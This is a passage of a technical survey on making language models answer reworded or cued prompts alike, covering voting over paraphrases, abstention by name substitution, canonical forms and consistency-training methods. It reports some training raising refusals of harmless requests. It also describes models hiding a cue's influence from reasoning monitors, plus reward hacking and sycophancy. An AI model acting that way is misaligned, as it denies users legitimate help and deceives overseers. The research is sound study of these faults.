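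Tahmasebi and Weber bound the final error rate by the sum of three terms: the error rate of the full group average, the share of questions on which the two leading answers are nearly tied, and a sampling error proportional to ln(|G|/δ)/|S|. More queries reduce only the sampling error.

### When the rewordings are paraphrases

The proof of invariance does not extend to paraphrases because they do not form a group. If two people word a question differently, the paraphrasing model can produce a different set of paraphrases for each, and the averaged answers can then differ. Some of the paraphrases will also be faulty.

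Tahmasebi and Weber measured both problems by having Phi-4-mini reword descriptions of graphs for Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a description only if a second query recovered exactly the original links from it. About 12% of descriptions failed this check for 12-node graphs, and 33% for 24-node graphs. With the descriptions that passed, rewording still improved link counting in 12-node graphs by 9.8 points over repetition. For 24-node graphs, the average over paraphrases was right 87% of the time, compared with 100% for exact renumberings of the same graphs. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own paraphrases, many were near duplicates, and link counting improved by only 0.7 points.

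In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 400 questions from each of six ordinary benchmarks at temperature 0.75. Voting over answers to paraphrased prompts raised accuracy by 1.8 points over a single answer. Voting over answers to prompts with typos raised it by 1.2 points, and voting over repeated answers to the same prompt raised it by 0.9. Paraphrasing beat repetition on five of the six benchmarks.

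Paraphrasing's lead over repetition was about 21 questions out of 2,400, and the two methods used only roughly the same number of queries. Each method used whichever of two, four or six answers had worked best on separate questions, and paraphrasing needed one more query to write the paraphrases. The gain was also smaller for stronger models. On a multilingual version of MMLU, it was 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest, which is one question in 400. Haiku with paraphrases (82.5%) did worse than a single answer from Sonnet (85.5%).

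More varied answers did not make the vote more accurate. Answers to versions with typos disagreed on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases and 22.8% for repeated sampling, yet typos helped less than paraphrases. For Opus, typos lowered accuracy from 88.25% to 87%. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that answers to damaged questions are often simply wrong, while the model can usually still answer a paraphrase correctly.

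Faghih and colleagues, however, found that in 39 of their 52 pairings of model and benchmark, the most common result across checked paraphrases was right less often than the answer to the original wording. Several differences could explain the conflict with Kozodoi and colleagues. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so their vote had no random errors to remove. On factual questions, they voted on the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". This pooled different wrong answers that would otherwise have split the vote. Benchmark questions may also be clearer than their paraphrases, or more likely to have appeared in the training data.

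Faghih and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, in which the model writes several paraphrases of a question and then answers once with all of them in its context. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models answered more questions correctly with this method. The table shows results for four of the seven.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right among questions attempted |
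|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

Faghih and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing helps a model retrieve stored knowledge. That may be true of GPT-4.1, but paraphrasing mainly made GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-8B guess more often. GPT-3.5-turbo gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra right one.

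### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

Disagreement between versions can also be a reason to give no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, apply this idea to questions that a model should answer from supplied documents. A model may ignore the documents and answer from memory, and it may do so every time. Their method makes memory less useful:

1. The model answers the original question.
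2. A program replaces the names in the question and the documents with invented ones of the same type, so that a person stays a person. It does this three times with different names.
3. The model answers each new version, and the program maps any invented name in the answer back to the original.
4. If fewer than two of the three answers match the first one, the system abstains.

In one example, a passage says that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question asks for his position in his final season. With his real name, the model answers "winger". With invented names in its place, the model answers "winger" once and responds twice that it has no information, so the system abstains.

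On 200 unanswerable questions, the method abstained 71% of the time, compared with 9% for a method that abstains when repeated samples disagree. This comparison favors the first method because Nguyen and colleagues chose questions on which repeated samples agreed. On a FaithEval test with only unanswerable questions, GPT-5.1 abstained 70% of the time with invented names and 16% with repeated samples. For two smaller models, the rates were about 65% and 46%. Always abstaining would score 100% on such a test, but the method abstained on only 0.3% to 2.9% of questions in two benchmarks of mostly answerable questions.

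The choice of transformation mattered a great deal. With invented names, GPT-5.1's answers matched the original 80% of the time when the documents supported the answer and 22% when they did not. When the researchers reworded the names without changing who they referred to, the rates were 81% and 80%, so consistency under that kind of paraphrase was almost useless for judging whether the documents supported the answer. Leaving out the step of mapping the answers back made the system less reliable on all three models.

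The method works only for questions whose answers are in the documents, because general knowledge cannot answer a question about an invented footballer. It also cannot catch an error that the model makes whichever name is used. Kozodoi and colleagues warn more generally that a large majority does not measure confidence, because voting can amplify confident mistakes.

### One standard form instead of many

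Rewriting every input into one standard form gives invariance with a single query. Let c be a rule that maps every member of an orbit to the same member, so that c(h·x) = c(x). Then f(c(h·x)) = f(c(x)), and the model is invariant. For the Paris question, the rule could list the cities alphabetically, and we would then map the answer's letter back to the original order.

Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, compare this method with averaging in theory. They bound how far a trained model's error on new inputs can differ from its error on the training data. The bound depends on how many small regions it takes to cover all the inputs the model may receive. If N is that number, then

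N(averaging) ≤ N(standard form) ≤ N(no invariance) ≤ |G| · N(averaging).

A standard form can therefore be as good as averaging or as bad as doing nothing, depending on whether similar inputs keep similar standard forms. Sorting a list of numbers is ideal, but sorting points in a plane by their first coordinate can be poor, because a tiny movement can reverse the order of two nearly tied points. Sorting options alphabetically has a similar weakness, since changing "The Hague" to "Hague" can move it from the end of the list to the start. Sverdlov and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, but report experiments in which averaging did better.

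Using an already trained language model also requires choosing which form to give it. A rule that ignored which forms are easier for Qwen2.5-7B would probably score about 38% on 24-node graphs, as a random version does, compared with 92% for the vote. A consistently easier format would do better, and so would one the model was trained on. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a very small transformer on one graph format, and it was perfect on that format. Averaging over 16 random versions gave 99.5% and took 16 times as much computation.

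There may be no single best wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models and found that one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the particular combination of phrasing and example. There is also no exact rule c for paraphrases. A language model would have to do the rewriting, and it might rewrite two equivalent questions differently.

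Partial standardization can still help. It did when Zhang, Cui and colleagues put probabilities into a standard form, although their templates made the conversion easy. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that automatically rewrites prompts to include precise technical terms and explicit instructions. In the best case, it reduced the variance of performance on code generation by 40.7%, but the precise terms may supply information that the original prompt lacked.

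The choice between these methods often depends on cost. Kozodoi and colleagues concede that one or two points of accuracy may not justify two to six times the expense, and they recommend paraphrasing mainly where a model's accuracy is between 40% and 80%. Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, which excludes most advice and other open-ended writing. None of these methods changes the model, so, as Sadrieh points out, it is still sensitive to wording whenever someone queries it without them.

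## Training a model to answer equivalent prompts alike

Training can make a model itself less sensitive to wording, so that nobody has to pay for extra queries later. The most direct method is data augmentation, which image researchers used when they trained networks on flipped and shifted photographs. For text, a developer takes a question with a known answer, writes several rewordings, and trains the model to give that answer to all of them. If x₁, …, xₖ are the wordings and y* is the correct answer, the loss to minimize is

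L(θ) = −Σⱼ log p_θ(y* | xⱼ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. For a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after one wording and 0.6 after another, the two terms are 0.11 and 0.51 (with natural logarithms), so most of the pressure falls on the wording that the model handles worse. The method needs correct labels, and a faulty paraphrase trains the model to give a wrong answer.

### Labelled questions with their paraphrases

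*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) uses a more elaborate version. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, giving three wordings per question. Choi kept only the questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unstable, meaning that it chose the right option in all eight orders of the options for only one or two of the three wordings.

Each training example paired a question with a paraphrase. The instructions told the model to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase with the same meaning, and check that it would choose the same option for both. Choi measured consistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question. The published score is a logarithm of the average standard deviation, converted back to percentage points in the table.

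| Model and subject | Accuracy, before and after | Spread between wordings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
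| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

The spread fell in five of the six cases, but the large improvements for Llama are probably exaggerated. The test questions were ones on which the original Llama had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would probably make it look more consistent on them. The other two models were not used to choose the questions, and where their spread fell, it fell by only 0.7 to 2.0 points. Llama also lost five points of accuracy in mathematics. Because the comparison is with models without the extra training, it does not separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of more training on labelled questions.

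### One training pair and four losses

Consistency training needs no labels because it uses the model's own behaviour on one version of a prompt as the target for another. Most of this work on language models concerns added cues rather than paraphrases. For example, a clean prompt x might ask which city is the capital of France, with the options A Paris, B Rome, C Madrid and D Lisbon. The cued prompt x' adds "I think the answer is C" before the same question. Four methods train the model to treat x' like x, but they differ in what must match. The parameters before training are written θ₀.

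Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the output text. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced it. The original model first answers the clean prompt, perhaps with "The capital of France is Paris, so the answer is A". This response, y, becomes the target for the cued prompt, and the loss is

L = −log p_θ(y | x').

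If the model gives y a probability of 0.3 after the cued prompt, the loss is 1.20, and it falls to 0.11 when the probability reaches 0.9. The loss does not depend on whether A is correct, so if the model had answered B to the clean prompt, training would reinforce B.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal states, and comes from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. If h(x) is the internal state at a given layer and token, the loss is

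L = average of ‖h_θ(x') − h_θ₀(x)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. In the example that covers the whole question, because the cue comes first. If the cue came last, it would cover almost nothing. Irpan and colleagues had first tried copying the clean states directly into a run on the cued prompt. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, this raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%, so states like these seemed a reasonable target.

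Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match attention patterns instead, in a method called AttCT. At each token, an attention head spreads weights that sum to 1 over the tokens it can draw on. When the model reads "C Madrid" in the cued prompt, a head might put much of its weight on the "C" in the user's opinion. If A is this set of weights, the loss is

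L = average of JSD(A_θ₀(x), A_θ(x'))

over layers, heads and the tokens that the two prompts share, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a head that gives two tokens the weights 0.9 and 0.1 in the clean prompt but 0.5 and 0.5 in the cued one, the divergence is about 0.15.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, use the example of a model that picks the suggested option in 40% of its responses with the cue and 5% without it. Let p be the rate with the cue, p₀ the rate without it, and T a marker that is 1 if a response picks C and 0 if it does not. Each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

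r = −(p − p₀)(T − p).

A response that picks C earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes C rarer until p reaches 5%, where every reward is zero. RMCT can also move the rates for several prompts towards their average, so it does not need a clean prompt. That would suit paraphrases, since no wording of a question is the clean one, but Imran and colleagues tested it only on cues.

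### Effects on the answers and on the written reasoning

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with BCT on one type of cue, a user's suggested answer. The suggestion made the model choose a particular wrong option 23 percentage points more often before training and 3 points more often afterwards. In a control model trained on its own responses to clean prompts, the effect fell only to 16 points. On eight other kinds of bias, such as misleading examples in the prompt, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points with BCT and to 38 in the control.

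This transfer depended on variety in the training data. When Chua and colleagues trained on 64 phrasings of the suggestion, placed at different points in the prompt, the average effect of the other biases fell by 37%. With one phrasing, it fell by 20%. BCT also barely reduced the effect of answer order. When the model had to say which of two answers was better, swapping them changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. If so, the model learned to ignore certain kinds of sentences, which is much narrower than learning to be invariant.

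Irpan and colleagues tested a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off. They measured how often it avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested and how accurately it answered ordinary MMLU questions.

| Training | Avoided the wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Old responses from GPT-3.5 as targets | 81.4% | 66.4% |
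| Preference for clean over cued responses | 73.0% | 89.6% |

BCT reduced failures from 14.0% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by about one point. ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and its reduction in failures is within the margin of error. Both did better on open models that had more room to improve. For example, BCT raised Gemma 2 27B's avoidance from 70.4% to 80.0% and ACT raised it to 82.4%, with slight gains in accuracy. The fourth row is a good argument for fresh targets, since imitating an older model badly damaged a better one. Both methods also made Gemini comply less often with disguised harmful requests. BCT had a much larger effect than ACT, but it also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests.

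Matching the whole text also discourages the model from mentioning the cue. The target response comes from a prompt with no cue, so BCT penalizes the model for writing "the user suggested C" as well as for choosing C. Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue and tested them on difficult questions with six kinds. In cases where adding the cue switched the answer to the suggested option, the models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. This makes the cue's influence harder to spot for anyone who monitors a model's reasoning. A control trained only on clean prompts did not change in this way.

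RMCT reduced cue following on the untrained cues as much as BCT in Llama and more in gpt-oss-20b. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, but it did significantly reduce mentions of the trained cue in gpt-oss-20b. RMCT also needed many more responses than BCT. It used only 64 training questions but drew 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all, while BCT used about 2,000 questions with one response each. Imran and colleagues drew a single response per prompt when testing, so some of the switches they counted will have been due to chance.

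### Cues that name the right answer

All of these tests used cues that point to a wrong answer, so a model could pass them by ignoring users' suggestions altogether. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested whether models do this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions, always placing the user's suggestion before the question.

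Every method made the models follow the trained cue less. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the effect of wrong suggestions, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least. Transfer to five other kinds of cue was weaker. RMCT transferred best, but on Gemma much of its advantage came from a new tendency to answer D, which made the model less likely to follow suggestions of A, B or C. The RMCT-trained Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue.

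To compare correct and wrong suggestions fairly, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly without help and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the two drops were nearly equal. Depending on the method and model, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. Averaged over all positions in the prompt, the drop for correct suggestions was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones, except with BCT on Llama, which barely reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues would have called a method selective if this ratio had been 0.5 or less.

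The training losses explain this, because a model minimizes each of them by ignoring the cue. In the training data, the suggestion was right on 239 questions (20%), no more often than a random guess among four options, so the models lost little by ignoring it there. But the losses don't depend on the correct answer, so the targets would have been the same if users had been right 90% of the time. An informed user's opinion is evidence that should sometimes change the answer, and these methods train models to ignore that too. On 144 of the 239 questions, Gemma's clean answer differed from the correct suggestion, so BCT trained it to keep its wrong answer.

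Gupta and colleagues tried two changes to BCT's targets. One shifted each target towards the suggested option, as if users were right 80% of the time. This weakened the training effect for both right and wrong cues, as expected, since a model that treats users as 80% reliable should follow many of their wrong suggestions. The other, more informative change used the correct labels to keep right targets, replace wrong ones when the cue was correct, and drop the rest. On Gemma, the ratio was still 1.06.

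### Cues in a new position

Moving the cue undid much of the benefit of training. Gupta and colleagues compared suggestions placed before and after the answer options, using ones that the original Llama had followed about equally often in both positions. ACT removed 82% of the effect of wrong suggestions placed before the options but only 17% when they came after. At the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the effect in both models. RMCT on Llama declined least, by 23 points between the front of the prompt and the position just after the options.

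The position of the cue may explain why Gupta and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of Gautam and colleagues, who found that AttCT removed about 98% of the effect of cues across five models. In Gupta and colleagues' main test, two thirds of the trained cues were not at the front of the prompt, where they had been in training. When the cue did come first, every method removed 80% to 100% of its effect.

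Training on cues in four positions made BCT work in both models when the cue came at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came first. The range of training positions doesn't fully explain why BCT depends on cue position. Another version of BCT depended much less on position even though all its training cues came first. That version computed its loss on the response alone, left out the general instruction data and used a higher learning rate.

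After training, the models still contained the route from cue to answer. Earlier work by the same group had identified a few attention heads that pick up the suggested letter and pass it to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they had on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, whereas resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. For ACT and AttCT, most of the learned change was in earlier layers, so these methods seem to reduce what reaches the heads. An intact route would explain why a cue in an unfamiliar place still affects the answer.

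Both models are small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, and several of the comparisons were exploratory. Gupta and colleagues wrote down their main predictions in advance, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched them. As predicted, every method made both models follow correct cues less.

### Consistency training on flawed models

Training a model to match its own behaviour can also reinforce its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults. They then applied ACT, BCT and five methods that generate new responses, select or revise them using a test of confidence, quality or agreement, and train the model on the result. The table shows how ACT and BCT changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points, averaged over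 20 runs.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading clue | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking means exploiting how a task is scored, for example by writing a program that only returns the answers to known test cases. Both methods reduced it in nearly every run. Sycophancy rose in most runs, although the result for BCT could be chance. Across all methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of runs.

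Africa and Mani prove a condition for when selecting responses by score makes a fault worse. Suppose a method draws k responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

η(s) = P(the response is faulty | its score is s).

Drawing more responses pushes up the highest score, and the chance of a fault changes with that score. If η never falls as the score rises, selection cannot reduce the chance of a fault, and any increase grows with k. Selection cannot increase that chance if η never rises with the score.

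For example, suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring ones and 20% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A single response is sycophantic 40% of the time. The better of two responses is high-scoring 75% of the time, so it is sycophantic 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50% of the time. The best of four is sycophantic 57.5% of the time. If the 60% and 20% were swapped, the rate would fall from 40% for a single response to 30% for the better of two and 22.5% for the best of four.

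This check is useful before training, but it explains few of the results. In most cases the chance of a fault varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores. In a test on reward hacking, drawing one response worked about as well as selecting from several. Plain training on the model's own most probable responses also reduced reward hacking by 7 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from changing the kind of text the model trains on, and that selection and revision mainly add sycophancy.

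They also suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults but not stable ones. Training responses written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where the responses followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to different prompts.

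### Why the same training helped Gemini

The results for Gemini and for the flawed models are compatible because the training teaches a model to respond to cued prompts as it already does to clean ones. With perfect matching, its responses to cued prompts would be faulty as often as its clean responses were, which is an improvement only if the clean responses were faulty less often to begin with. Gemini chose the suggested wrong option 14% of the time, but without a suggestion it got fewer than 10% of questions wrong in total, so its clean responses were a good target. Irpan and colleagues state that their methods assume good behaviour on clean prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

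Africa and Mani give the same explanation for the difference. Their models were already sycophantic, so the responses used as targets often contained the fault. This is still puzzling, because a clean prompt such as "find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21" gives the model no opinion to agree with. The copied fault must have been more general, perhaps a habit of confirming and praising. The comparison between starting models supports their account better. Averaged over methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama models and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned versions, which presumably had less of the fault to begin with.

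### Consistency as a general training aim

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency in general instead of fixing sycophancy, sensitivity to paraphrase and factual contradictions one at a time. Once a developer has written down the relation for each case, the same training methods apply to all of them. Pres and colleagues also hope that training on some relations will make models respect others, just as training on some instructions gave models a general ability to follow instructions. The evidence for this is mixed so far, since BCT failed with answer order and transfer to new cues was weak.

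One worry is lost ability. A model that gives every prompt the same answer is perfectly consistent, and a less extreme model might avoid contradictions by becoming vague or overcautious. Pres and colleagues reply that consistency should never be the only objective. Developers can maximize

ordinary objective + λ E[φ],

where φ is 0 for consistent responses and −1 for inconsistent ones, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective penalizes useless answers. They add that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile where people need to predict and audit a model. The measured losses are mostly modest. They were one to three points for Gemini and at most five for the models that Gupta and colleagues trained.

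Consistency training can also make a model rigid, so that it stays accurate on standard questions but stops responding to context that should matter. Pres and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows when this happens. They say they want to remove specific inconsistencies, not make models perfectly consistent. A relation can also require responses to differ, for instance when two users have stated different values. This is a fair answer in principle, but someone has to write the exceptions into the relation. The four methods that Gupta and colleagues tested had no exception for correct suggestions, and the models became less responsive to those suggestions.

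Consistency training therefore depends heavily on the choice of relation. Pres and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that consistency is easier to check than to produce, and that language models can propose the related prompts. Neither point helps if the relation is wrong, and their relation for sycophancy is wrong when users know the answer. To correct it, a developer needs to know how often users are right, which requires the kind of labels that consistency training was meant to avoid. Gupta and colleagues cite one method that uses labels, training models on cues that are right half the time and rewarding correct answers. Its models still perform well when the cue is right.
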